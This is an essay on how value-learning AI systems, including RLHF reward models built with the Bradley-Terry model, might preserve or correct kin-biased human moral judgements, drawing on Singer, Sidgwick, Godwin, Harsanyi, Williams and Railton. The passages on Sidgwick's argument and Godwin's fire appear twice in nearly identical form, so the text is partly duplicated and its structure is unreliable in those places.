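# How value-learning systems should treat partial, kin-biased human moral judgements

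## What partial moral judgements are and how a machine learns from them

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a machine infers its goals from human choices, ratings or stated judgements, instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designers. Designers use it because many goals are much easier to recognise than to write down. The judgements it learns from are often partial, meaning that people give some interests more weight because of the relationship between the people affected and the person acting or judging. Partiality toward relatives is called kin bias. "Bias" here means a tendency, which may or may not be a mistake.

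Suppose a ferry is sinking and a mother, Ruth, has time to save either her daughter or two strangers. She saves her daughter, and the people watching from the shore approve. A value-learning machine could interpret her choice and their approval in several ways. Perhaps the daughter's life matters more than the two strangers' lives. Perhaps Ruth merely cares more about her daughter, and nobody else has reason to. Perhaps any parent is permitted, or even required, to do what she did. Or perhaps she acted wrongly and the onlookers, many of them parents, excused it. All of these interpretations fit the evidence, but they imply different actions when the machine has to advise someone else or steer the lifeboat itself.

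Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue aims people can endorse. Its technical part is getting a machine to absorb a set of values reliably, and its normative part is choosing those values. More records of what people choose and approve, in shipwrecks for example, would help with the technical part but would not settle the normative part, because even a perfect record leaves open whether people choose and approve rightly. The two parts are connected, because a designer who picks a format for collecting judgements often also decides, without noticing, how much partiality the system learns.

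### Conduct, preferences and norms

Ruth's case mixes three kinds of data. The first is conduct, such as whom people rescue, whom they give the spare room, and whom they leave money to in a will. Conduct reflects fear, habit and ignorance as well as values, and people sometimes regret it. The second is first-person preferences, which are wishes that favour particular people, such as "save my daughter". The third is partial norms, which are general judgements that anyone may, or must, favour their own, such as "parents may put their own children first".

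A second ferry case shows how preferences and norms can differ. Another mother, Ines, can save either her own son or two other children, one of whom is Ruth's daughter. Ruth's first-person preference is that Ines save the two children. If Ruth holds a partial norm, it permits Ines to save her son instead. Ruth can have both attitudes at once, even if that is painful. A machine could not infer from her conduct on the first ferry alone whether she holds the norm.

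People's answers do shift with the kind of data a researcher asks for. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students stories in which sacrificing one person would save several others. After each story the students answered two questions: "Is it acceptable to" do it, and "Would you" do it. For half of the students the researchers varied the victim, who was a parent, sibling or child in one version, a more distant relative in another, then a friend, then a stranger. With a stranger as the victim, students called the sacrifice acceptable about 50% of the time and said they would carry it out 58% of the time. With a close relative the figures were 38% and 30%. (The paper prints these numbers under the caption of a neighbouring table; the row labels show where they belong.)

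Closeness to the victim lowered the share of yes answers by 12 percentage points when students were asked whether the act was acceptable, and by 28 when they were asked whether they would do it. A machine trained on the "would you" answers would pick up more than twice as much kin bias as one trained on the "acceptable" answers, even though the same students read the same stories. Both sets are pencil-and-paper answers, so they show what students expect of themselves, which may differ from what they would do on a sinking ferry.

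Approval of partiality is also common, though it depends on what is at stake. *The costs of being consequentialist* reports that 70% of participants endorsed helping a family member over impartially helping a greater number of people. The figure was 83% when the help was money and 55% when it was time. This is evidence of a norm of partiality, or at least of a permission, but almost half of the participants did not endorse favouring family when the help was time. The finding also concerns help rather than rescue, so applying it to Ruth's case requires caution.

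### How a partial norm can hold for everyone

A moral judgement can be general and still partial. "My daughter first" is partial, and so is the rule that everyone should put their own child first, because it gives each person an agent-relative reason. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, as "help my child" does, while an agent-neutral reason contains no such reference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the difference, following Thomas Nagel, with a phone call. Suppose you have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If all that counts is that the call would make someone happy, then a stranger whom it would cheer just as much gives you just as strong a reason. The principle behind the reason is:

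For any person p and act A: if A will make someone happy, p has a reason to promote A.

If it counts that she is your friend, the principle changes by a word or two:

For any person p and act A: if A will make p's friend happy, p has a reason to promote A.

The condition now mentions p, so the reason is agent-relative. Philosophers have defined this distinction in other ways, some incompatible with Nagel's, but his version is the easiest to carry over to a machine because the form of the principle shows whether a reason is agent-relative.

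Both principles open with "for any person p" and are universal, in the sense that whoever accepts the reason for one agent must accept it for every other agent in relevantly similar circumstances. Ruth's norm, "any parent may save their own child first", is universal too, since it names no one and gives Ines the same permission as Ruth. Testing for universality therefore does not filter out partiality. A designer who discards every judgement that its author would not extend to others will remove "save my daughter, whoever else drowns" but keep "every parent may put their own child first", which is still partial.

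The two sorts of principle do differ in whether they give people a shared aim. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011), David McNaughton and Piers Rawling point out that duties to one's family give each person a distinct aim, since I must care for my family and you for yours. They contrast this with simple consequentialism, the view that everyone's one duty is to bring about as much good as possible. A simple consequentialist can agree that parental care is valuable, but everyone then shares the aim of having as much of it in the world as possible. That aim requires me to neglect my own children whenever doing so would increase the total.

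A value-learning machine can make the same mistake. From thousands of examples of parents looking after their children, it may learn the agent-neutral goal of increasing parental care, even though the parents meant something agent-relative, that each of them should look after their own child. It would then advise Ruth to abandon her daughter if the story would make enough other parents attentive.

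The reference back to the agent causes a further difficulty when a machine learns the principle, because the machine has no child on the ferry. If it learns that p has a reason to save p's child, somebody still has to decide whether p is the user, the owner, the people who supplied the judgements, or each person the machine deals with in turn. An assistant that takes p to be its user helps Ruth reach her daughter, while a rescue drone that takes p to be its owner passes over other people's children to save the owner's. More human examples can't settle who p is, because the agent in all of them is a human being with relatives.

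### Three things that "impartial" can mean

The words "partial" and "impartial" are unclear until one says toward whom and in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial between her children in the care she gives them, partial to all five over other people's children, and impartial between the job candidates, for whom merit matters in a way it does not for her children. There is therefore no answer to whether she is an impartial person in general.

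The moral philosopher Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, separates three senses of the word that bear on morality.

One kind of impartiality is the even application of rules, which Hooker describes as being guided solely by the distinctions the rule itself makes. Bernard Gert instead holds that an agent is impartial toward a group only if it makes no difference to the agent's actions which members gain or lose. Hooker's counterexample is a rule that people should spend their own time or money on friends and family rather than strangers when the benefit would be about the same size. This rule requires people to consider who benefits, but they can still apply it evenly. A lifeguard would apply a partial rule unevenly if he let Ruth save her own child first but refused to let a father he dislikes do the same.

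Another sense is equal benevolence as the direct guide to each decision, so that a benefit to a stranger always counts exactly as much as the same benefit to one's partner, child or mother. This sense applies impartial beneficence, the view that one should promote everyone's good and count equal interests equally whoever has them, to every choice. By this standard, other things being equal, Ruth should have gone for the two strangers. Hooker thinks deciding this way suits certain official roles, within limits, but is wrong as a general guide to private life.

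The remaining sense is impartial assessment of the rules themselves. One asks which rules it would be best for everyone to accept, giving no extra weight to oneself or one's circle. The best rules may leave people a great deal of room to favour their own, and Hooker expects that they would, within limits. He thinks it would be wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life when one could give a stranger an extra decade. He leaves a large grey area between the cases where favouritism is clearly fine and those where it clearly is not, and the choice between one daughter and two strangers may well lie inside it.

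Impartial assessment also requires more than agent-neutrality. Hooker imagines someone who judges moral rules by how well they serve the best songwriters, though he neither writes songs nor knows anyone who does. His standard is agent-neutral because it makes no reference to himself, but it does not show equal concern for everyone. A machine could likewise favour some people over others even if its values contained no self-referential terms such as "my family".

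Of the three senses, only equal benevolence conflicts directly with Ruth's choice. Applying rules evenly is compatible with her norm, and assessing rules impartially might even support it. People can therefore approve of her choice for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main dispute between "partialists" and "impartialists" as one over whether some morally admirable partiality cannot be reduced to any impartial standard. Hooker can approve because a rule that permits Ruth's choice serves everyone well, while a partialist can approve simply because the girl is her daughter. The two approvals look identical in a data set, but if circumstances changed so that the rule no longer served everyone well, only the partialist would still approve.

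### From comparisons to a score

The best-known method for teaching human preferences to language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Engineers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of several stages in current practice, alongside training on example answers and on problems where a program can check the result.

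The step from pairs to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces it to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952 and calls it the prevalent approach. It supposes that each option a has a hidden score r(a), and that the probability of a rater preferring a to b is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

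When the scores are equal, the probability is one half. A lead of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded preferences as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice, averaged over all the pairs.

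Suppose Ruth asks what she should do, and raters choose between answer a, "save your daughter", and answer b, "save the two strangers". If 70% of raters pick a, its best-fitting lead in score over b is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. If 83% pick a, the lead is about 1.59, and if 55% do, about 0.20. These percentages are borrowed from *The costs of being consequentialist* to give a sense of scale; its participants were not rating a machine's answers. The language model is then trained toward the answer with the higher score. Depending on how strongly the engineers optimise for that score, a modest majority among raters can lead the model to favour that answer consistently.

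The score combines the raters' choices into one number without recording their reasons. Some raters thought that Ruth was obliged to save her daughter, some thought that she was permitted to, and some simply pictured their own child.

### Where partiality gets in

Partiality can enter the data through the raters, who differ in how impartial they are. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, participants who scored higher on a scale of impartial beneficence judged it less wrong to help a greater number of people instead of a relative. The correlation was weak (0.22), so recruiting raters by such a scale would shift the data only somewhat. Raters' judgements can also depend on their own ties. Those with no personal connection to a scenario mostly express norms, but a rater whose own town or profession appears in the prompt may also have a personal preference.

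Replacing people with a language model does not obviously help. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that instructs the model to act as "an impartial judge" between two assistants' answers and not to be swayed by the answers' order or length or by the assistants' names. This is the even application of rules that Hooker describes. A model can follow these instructions and still always prefer the answer that puts Ruth's daughter first.

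Kin bias also enters the data through the wording of the questions. Answers differ between "how right?" and "how wrong?", as they do between "acceptable" and "would you". *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes an experiment in which participants rated the sacrifice of one person to save five others, who were strangers, cousins or the participant's own children. The identity of the five affected ratings of how right the act was more than ratings of how wrong it was, so a data set built on "how right?" will contain more kin bias than one built on "how wrong?".

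Pairwise comparison handles permissions poorly. Someone who believes that Ruth may save either her daughter or the two strangers has no ranking to report. If the form requires a choice, the rater picks one, and the permission is recorded as a preference. Lambert notes that even when raters indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, the most common practice is to reduce this to a chosen and a rejected answer. A slight inclination toward the daughter then counts the same as a conviction that any other choice would be monstrous.

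The last step is pooling the answers. The standard reward model scores an answer given a prompt, with no term for who rated it. When raters disagree, the model treats the disagreement as noise around a single underlying score. That is reasonable when one rater has misread the question. It is much less reasonable when Ruth and Ines each want their own child saved, because neither has made an error and there is no single score that both are trying to estimate. First-person preferences like these conflict and may cancel out when pooled, but a partial norm that both mothers share remains because their ratings agree on it.

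Designers must decide what to do about the partiality that passes into a machine's learned values. This is a question for the normative part of alignment, and it has four competing answers. Preservation keeps the partiality, on the ground that favouring one's own is part of what people value and often part of what they owe. Correction makes the learned values more impartial than the judgements they came from, on the ground that a stranger's life matters as much as a daughter's. Extrapolation settles the matter by what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and understood themselves better. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have a powerful AI act on the wishes that humanity would share after such reflection. A division of roles requires impartiality from institutions and from machines that act on everyone's behalf, but leaves Ruth, and perhaps a machine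 that works for her alone, free to put her daughter first.

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian of the nineteenth century, tried to derive equal concern from propositions that he found as evident as the axioms of arithmetic. The argument of Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, has two premises:

1. From the point of view of the universe, the good of any one individual is no more important than the good of any other, unless there are special grounds for thinking that more good is likely to come about in one case.
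2. A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, as far as his efforts can attain it, and not merely at one part of it.
3. Therefore each of us is morally bound to regard any other individual's good as much as his own, except where it is smaller, or where he is less able to know or achieve it.

Sidgwick reaches the first premise by comparing people with moments in time. Someone who takes a small pleasure today over a larger one next year, merely because today comes first, is reasoning badly. The goods of different moments are parts of one life. Sidgwick thinks the goods of different people are likewise parts of one universal good, so the size of a good does not depend on whose it is.

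One can accept all of this and still reject the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Nagel, who agrees that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe but asks whether that view should dominate our practical reasoning when each of us has our own life to live. *Bound to Aim at Good Generally* (Paytas, 2015) recounts a related doubt of Sidgwick's. He found it just as well justified that sacrificing one's own happiness to any other end is irrational, and he concluded that practical reason was divided against itself.

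Paytas defends Sidgwick's conclusion but identifies three gaps in the derivation. First, an egoist can insist that "good" always means good for some particular person. Second, partiality toward loved ones may itself be part of the good. Third, some of Sidgwick's closest followers, including Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp, deny that reason requires us to aim at all good equally. The second gap matters most for a value-learning machine. Paytas tries to close it by arguing that loving partiality is good only derivatively. If he is wrong, a machine that served everyone's good would have to protect some of Ruth's partiality for its own sake.

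### Godwin's fire

William Godwin had drawn the same conclusion about relatives, more bluntly, in 1793. In his example, a palace is on fire and a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon, who is planning a book that will improve thousands of readers, or the archbishop's chambermaid. Godwin says the rescuer should save the archbishop, because his life will do more for the general good, even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's wife or mother.

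## The case for correcting learned values toward impartiality

The case for correction starts from the two strangers on Ruth's ferry, who each had as much to lose by drowning as her daughter did. If that is what matters, the onlookers' approval is evidence of how people feel about parents, not of what ought to happen, and a machine that learns to approve as they do has learned a mistake. The philosophers who made this case were writing about how people should live, so applying their conclusions to machines requires a further argument.

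### Singer's drowning child

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote while nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million. Singer thought that people in rich countries were acting wrongly by not giving more, for these reasons:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
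2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving up things that matter far less, such as clothes they buy only to look well dressed.
4. Therefore they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Singer illustrates with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, though it will muddy his clothes. The premise applies however far away the child is and however many other people could help. Singer grants that we may once have had good reason to look after those nearby first, since we knew better what they needed, but he thinks fast communication and professional relief workers have removed most of that reason.

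Premise 2 counts against Ruth less than one might expect. On Singer's definition, a sacrifice is of comparable importance if it causes something comparably bad, involves doing something wrong in itself, or fails to promote a comparable good. Someone who believes that abandoning one's child is wrong in itself can therefore accept the premise and still save the daughter. But the premise plainly rules out putting a daughter's birthday party ahead of a stranger's life.

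Singer also offers a weaker version, on which we must prevent very bad things unless we would have to sacrifice something morally significant. He prefers the stronger one, which would have us give until a further gift would cause as much suffering to ourselves or our dependents as it relieved among the refugees. That standard counts one's own children exactly as much as anyone else's, which conflicts with how parents ordinarily treat their children. A designer who accepts only the weaker version has grounds for a limited correction, which stops small favours to relatives from taking priority over preventing grave harms to strangers and leaves most other partiality alone.

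### Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

Singer leaves his readers to decide what is morally significant. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian of the nineteenth century, tried to derive equal concern from propositions that he found as evident as the axioms of arithmetic. The argument of Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. From the point of view of the universe, the good of any one individual is no more important than the good of any other, unless there are special grounds for thinking that more good is likely to come about in one case.
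2. A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, as far as his efforts can attain it, and not merely at one part of it.
3. Therefore each of us is morally bound to regard any other individual's good as much as his own, except where it is smaller, or where he is less able to know or achieve it.

Sidgwick reaches the first premise by comparing people with moments in time. Someone who takes a small pleasure today over a larger one next year, merely because today comes first, is reasoning badly, since both pleasures are parts of one life. He thinks the goods of different people are likewise parts of one universal good, so a good is no larger because it is mine rather than someone else's.

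One can accept all of this and still reject the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Nagel, who grants that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe but asks whether that view should dominate our practical reasoning, given that each of us has a life of our own to live. Sidgwick had a related doubt, which *Bound to Aim at Good Generally* (Paytas 2015) recounts. He thought the claim that sacrificing one's own happiness to any other end is irrational was just as well justified, and he concluded that practical reason was divided against itself.

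Paytas defends the impartial conclusion but identifies three gaps in the derivation. First, an egoist can insist that "good" always means good for some particular person. Second, partiality toward loved ones may itself be part of the good. Third, two of Sidgwick's leading followers, Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp, deny that reason requires us to aim at all good equally. The second gap matters most for a value-learning machine, and Paytas tries to close it by arguing that loving partiality is good only derivatively. If he is wrong, a machine that served everyone's good would have to protect some of Ruth's partiality as good in itself.

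### Godwin's fire

William Godwin had reached the same conclusion about relatives, more bluntly, in 1793. He imagines a palace fire in which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon, who is conceiving a book that will improve thousands of readers, or the archbishop's chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop, whose life will do more for the general good, even if the chambermaid were Godwin's own wife or mother. He asks what "magic" in the pronoun "my" could overturn that truth. The third edition of his *An Enquiry concerning Political Justice*, in 1798, toned down some of the politics and added chapters on the value of human sympathy. A revised text of the chapter, *Of Justice*, keeps the verdict but changes the servant to a valet and the relative to a brother or father.

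Godwin supports the verdict with an argument about gratitude. He says two men cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because my benefactor cannot be both better and worse than yours. The argument works only if preferring someone means claiming that he is worth more. Ruth does not claim that her daughter is worth more than Ines's son. She has an agent-relative reason to save her daughter, Ines has a matching reason to save her son, and neither reason contradicts the other. Godwin assumes that all reasons are agent-neutral, which is the point in dispute.

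Godwin's impartiality is also far from what most people mean by equal concern. He thinks the archbishop is worth more than the servant, and a lifeboat crew following his principles would assess passengers' usefulness before rescuing anyone. He expected few people to hesitate between an archbishop and his chambermaid, but he does not seem to have sought the views of chambermaids. Whoever rated people's usefulness would also be influenced by their own prejudices.

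John Taurek, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, held that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin, since that gives each of them an equal chance. On Ruth's ferry, a utilitarian who counts lives saves the two strangers, Godwin saves whoever will do the most good, and Taurek tosses the coin. All three are impartial, so a designer told to make a machine "more impartial" still has to choose a standard of impartiality.

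### Harsanyi's observer

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed a standard that gives everyone the same weight and fits into a formula. He distinguished people's personal preferences, which may favour themselves and those close to them, from their moral preferences, which they form by seriously trying to give everyone's interests equal weight. To work out the moral preferences, he imagined an observer who must choose between outcomes while having an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people involved. If the observer follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, they will choose the outcome x with the highest average:

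W(x) = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)] / n

Here n is the number of people and uᵢ(x) measures how well person i fares in outcome x. Expected utility theory has its own conditions, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* lists in explaining a companion result. One is that anyone who ranks A no lower than B, and B no lower than C, must rank A no lower than C. Another is that adding the same chance of some further prospect to two options does not change which is better. The formula also requires that we can compare one person's gain with another's loss.

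Including mothers' love for their children in this calculation strengthens the observer's case for saving the strangers. Suppose that survival is worth 1 to each person in the water, drowning is worth 0, and a mother loses an amount g if her child drowns. The strangers have mothers too, so six people are involved. If Ruth saves her daughter, one person survives and two mothers grieve, for an average of (1 − 2g)/6. If she saves the strangers, two people survive and one mother grieves, for an average of (2 − g)/6. The second average is higher by (1 + g)/6, which increases with g.

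That result depends on asking the observer about a single rescue. An observer who could be any child, including one whose mother would leave her to save a larger group, might prefer a general rule that lets parents save their own children. The device would then lead to a view like Hooker's, in which impartial assessment supports partial rules. Rawls made a different objection, that utilitarian reasoning does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Average welfare can rise even when one person loses everything, and that person does not experience the average.

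### Why the argument might be stronger for machines

Few authors argue directly that value-learning systems should correct for partiality toward kin. The argument has to combine the philosophy above with facts about training, and it has not yet received the long scrutiny that the philosophy has.

The historical argument for correction is that human judgement has often excluded people who plainly count. Respectable people in many countries once accepted slavery, and for much longer accepted that women should not vote. A machine trained on the ratings of the time would have learned both views with high confidence. Checking whether raters would apply their judgements universally would not have helped much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a racist can sincerely hold that one race's welfare matters more and that everybody, including the victims, ought to agree.

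Those views eventually changed, and the worry is that machines that learn values at scale might make such change harder. Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer that ignores outsiders to one that considers them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting score for the preferred answer is higher by the natural logarithm of 95/5, about 2.94, and a language model that engineers optimise hard for the score will give that answer nearly every time. The view of the other 5% almost disappears from the model's answers, whereas in ordinary life they would go on arguing for it with their neighbours.

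The answers may then shape the next round of ratings. Singer observed that what people are likely to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. A proposal that everyone give half their income looks absurd where a wealthy man who gives 5% is considered very generous. If millions of people take moral advice from one system, its answers become part of what they expect of each other, and some of those people will later rate the system's answers.

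However, past exclusions are a good reason to build in a minimum weight for everyone, but a weaker reason to make a daughter count the same as a stranger. A slaveholder denied that some people's interests counted for much at all, which Ruth does not do. The worry about permanence also applies to correction, since a corrected system could fix its designers' errors in place just as firmly. Godwin's ranking of archbishops and servants is the sort of error to expect. Keeping the system easy to retrain would address much of the worry without any correction. The argument is strongest where a system is hard to revise and its decisions affect people who had no part in rating it.

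In a stylised model, the learned score for an outcome is the sum, over everyone affected, of wᵢ × uᵢ, where uᵢ is how well person i fares and wᵢ is how much the raters care about that person. Correction would replace the w's with equal weights but keep the human evidence about u, since people know a great deal about what it is like to lose a child or go hungry. Suppose the choice is between saving a daughter and saving two strangers, with u equal to 1 for each person saved and 0 otherwise. If raters give the daughter a weight of 3 and each stranger a weight of 1, saving her scores 3 and saving the strangers scores 2. If everyone has a weight of 1, the scores are 1 and 2. A real reward model gives only the total, so engineers cannot reset the weights directly. They would have to change the questions, the raters or the instructions, and then test whether the partiality had gone.

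### Impartial among whom?

The arguments for impartiality differ on who should receive equal weight. They differ least on living people, whom Singer, Sidgwick and Harsanyi all count equally, however distant, while Godwin weighs them by worth.

Impartial theories disagree about how to count future people. Sidgwick holds that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, though our effects on future people are less certain. Where we can influence how many people will exist, he thinks we should maximise the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who is certain to be one of the people who exist, considers only the average. If the choice is between 100 people at a happiness of 10 and 150 people at 8, Sidgwick would prefer the larger population, because its total is 1,200 rather than 1,000, while the observer would prefer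 the smaller. The weight given to future people can also change how much help living strangers receive. In a later postscript, Singer gave future famine so much weight that he saw a serious argument for refusing aid to countries that would do nothing to slow population growth. Living strangers would then lose some of the help that his original argument supported.

Sidgwick is again the most inclusive on animals. He calls it arbitrary and unreasonable to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, though he admits that comparing animals' pleasures with ours is even more obscure than comparing one person's with another's. Singer's examples in 1972 are all human, but his second premise covers anything bad, so it extends to animal suffering if such suffering is bad. Godwin ranks a man above a beast because a man is capable of a more refined happiness. Harsanyi's observer might turn out to be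 any member of society, so using his method requires first deciding whether animals are members.

The arguments above do not directly address artificial minds, so we have to extend the criteria ourselves. Sidgwick's criterion would include only those machines that feel pleasure or pain, and whether any do is an open question of fact. Godwin's has the stranger implication that a machine with higher faculties and a finer happiness than ours would outrank us, as we outrank animals.

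How far the designer has to depart from the ratings also depends on whose interests the system is meant to count. Distant strangers could in principle become raters, but animals and people not yet born can't, so their interests enter the data only as far as raters care about them. Recruiting a more varied panel will not fix that. A designer who wants the system to count them equally must specify most of that concern directly rather than have the system learn it from the ratings.

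### Does impartiality demand too much?

If Singer's stronger principle is right, most people in rich countries ought to give away most of what they have and, as he accepts, work full time to relieve great suffering. Under strict consequentialism, a mother must not feed her own children when feeding hungrier strangers would do more good. Many philosophers think that a theory with these implications must be mistaken, and Bernard Williams thought it a kind of moral error even to consider sacrificing one's wife for impersonal justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites James Griffin, who argues that we cannot have a duty to do what lies outside normal human motivation, because we can only be obliged to do what we can do.

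Singer replies that the fault may lie in our ordinary standards. A conclusion is not false just because people dislike it or rarely live up to it. He also answers a more practical objection, which he attributes to Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that ordinary people will give up on morality altogether if its demands are far beyond their capacities. Singer thinks this is unlikely, and that the risk is worth taking to end widespread starvation.

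A more conciliatory reply is that impartial aims permit much partial conduct. Sidgwick himself says that each person should chiefly look after a limited number of others, roughly according to how closely they are connected, because this best serves universal good. Frank Jackson similarly argues that a dedicated consequentialist does good most efficiently by concentrating on a small group. Even Godwin lets a man provide for his own family first in ordinary cases, though not when something more urgent competes. If so, a corrected machine would usually tell Ruth to look after her daughter, and would depart from her judgement only when the stakes for others were very high, as on the ferry.

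A machine has, as far as anyone knows, no life of its own to give up. A rescue drone that steers toward two strangers has no child to abandon, so Nagel's question about having one's own life to live has little force against it. But impartiality still demands a sacrifice from Ruth when the machine spends her money or tells her to leave her daughter in the water. Griffin's point then applies to her, and Urmson's worry becomes a commercial one, since she can switch to a system that gives kinder advice.

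The other change weakens the conciliatory reply. People do well to concentrate on those they know partly because they understand their needs. A system that understands a distant family's needs as well as those of Ruth's family no longer has that reason to favour Ruth's family, just as Singer thought relief workers had removed it for donors. As the machine becomes better informed, its impartiality therefore demands more of whoever has to make the sacrifices. This makes demandingness a serious objection to correcting what a machine asks of people, but a fairly weak objection to correcting how it uses resources that belong to no one in particular.

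### Does the designer impose his own values?

Value learning was supposed to spare designers from writing their own values into the machine. Most participants in *The costs of being consequentialist* thought it right to help a relative ahead of a greater number of strangers. If most people share that view, a designer who trains it out puts his own judgement above theirs for everyone who uses the system.

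A common answer is that designers cannot avoid influencing the result, because their choice of question affects how much kin bias people's answers show, as the answers to Tassy and colleagues' two questions demonstrated. This is true, but it doesn't entitle designers to choose the result, just as having to decide where to put polling stations doesn't entitle a returning officer to choose the winner.

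Singer would reply that how people actually judge has no bearing on whether his conclusion is valid. But even if impartial beneficence is correct, that alone does not entitle a company to build it into other people's advisers without their agreement. The designer also can't claim that experts have settled the matter, because philosophers as close to Sidgwick as Parfit and Crisp reject his second premise.

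Correction looks less like an imposition if it rests on something people already accept. Singer chose premises he expected almost anyone to accept, and Sidgwick believed that a "plain man", asked whether he might gain his own happiness by sacrificing the greater happiness of someone else, would unhesitatingly say no. Most people find abstract principles of impartiality plausible but judge particular cases more partially. The designer can therefore claim to be holding people to their own principles, but is still choosing which of their judgements should give way, and they might prefer to revise the principle. Some defenders of correction add that the evolutionary explanation of partial judgements undermines them, but that claim needs a separate argument.

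The best reply to this objection is that the two strangers did not agree to be governed by the preferences of raters who would rather save someone else. If a system that decides who gets a place in the lifeboat keeps the raters' partiality, it imposes that partiality on everyone outside their circle. Whether or not the designer corrects for partiality, someone's values are imposed without consent. The designer can at least defend equal weights to each person in the water. That defence is much weaker when Ruth asks how to spend her own savings, because she has an obvious claim to a say and the strangers do not.

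## The case for preserving partiality as people hold it

Defenders of preservation can accept that each stranger's death would be as great a loss as the death of Ruth's daughter. They don't think this settles what Ruth should do, because she also has a reason to save her daughter that no impartial sum includes. If they are right, a system that corrects for Ruth's partiality removes part of morality along with any prejudice.

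### One thought too many

Bernard Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If his full reason for saving her is that she is his wife and that morality permits a man to save his wife in such situations, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Williams holds that we become alienated from people we are deeply attached to when we respond to them because a moral principle condones it.

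The man saves his wife either way. The complaint is that he does so because of a principle rather than simply because she is his wife, so it applies even to a principle that always favours wives.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, gives a less dramatic example. John seems a model husband. When a friend admires his devotion to his wife, Anne, he explains that people should help when they are in a specially good position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. He adds that he is fond of her, so helping is no great burden. This is all true and kindly meant, but Anne might be hurt to hear it, because she would like him to care for her partly for her own sake.

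The reason behind a learned behaviour matters because it determines what the system does in new cases. Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, consider someone who gives people's interests more weight the more confident he is that he can help them. He usually favours his friends, because he knows them best. But he will favour a stranger whenever his evidence about the stranger is slightly better, and a friend could reasonably hope for more than that. A machine that had learned this reason for helping a particular person would look after her in every training example, but would leave her once it had good enough records on somebody else.

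### Railton's reply

Railton is a consequentialist, and he thinks John has confused a standard with a method. Objective consequentialism is the standard that the right act is whichever available act would in fact do the most good. Subjective consequentialism is the method of trying to work out the best act at every choice and then doing it. Someone can accept the standard and drop the method wherever it works badly. Railton compares such a person to a tennis player who plays better once he stops thinking about winning and becomes absorbed in the game.

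Railton's improved example is a husband, Juan, who says he looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help, Juan replies that close marriages make the world better, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was neediest. He adds that he can't always put family first. Juan does not ordinarily act for the sake of doing right, but he would try to lead a different life if he thought his own morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition on his motives.

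A value-learning system could copy the arrangement. It would make everyday decisions using partial dispositions learned from people like Juan, and a separate periodic review would assess whether those dispositions did more harm than good.

*The Alienation Objection* contrasts Railton's strategy with a simpler one, in which a utilitarian's direct concern for particular people can be part of his concern for everybody. The husband's motives then include concern for Linda herself, but she has the same standing in them as everyone else.

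Railton's reply answers the complaint about motives well. It is a weaker defence of Ruth's choice, because he accepts that an act can come from the best dispositions a person could have and still be wrong. On his view, Ruth may be the sort of mother the world needs and still have acted wrongly on the ferry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* quotes Richard Arneson's version of this consequence, that one sometimes ought to become a friend even though doing so disposes one to do wrong. Arneson rightly sees no contradiction in that. But people who approve of Ruth's choice usually mean that she acted rightly, and Railton can agree only that she has good dispositions.

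The dispositions that do the most good also need not be loving ones. Baker and Maguire suggest that it might often do more good to want to abandon one's family, make millions at a hedge fund and give the money to the poor.

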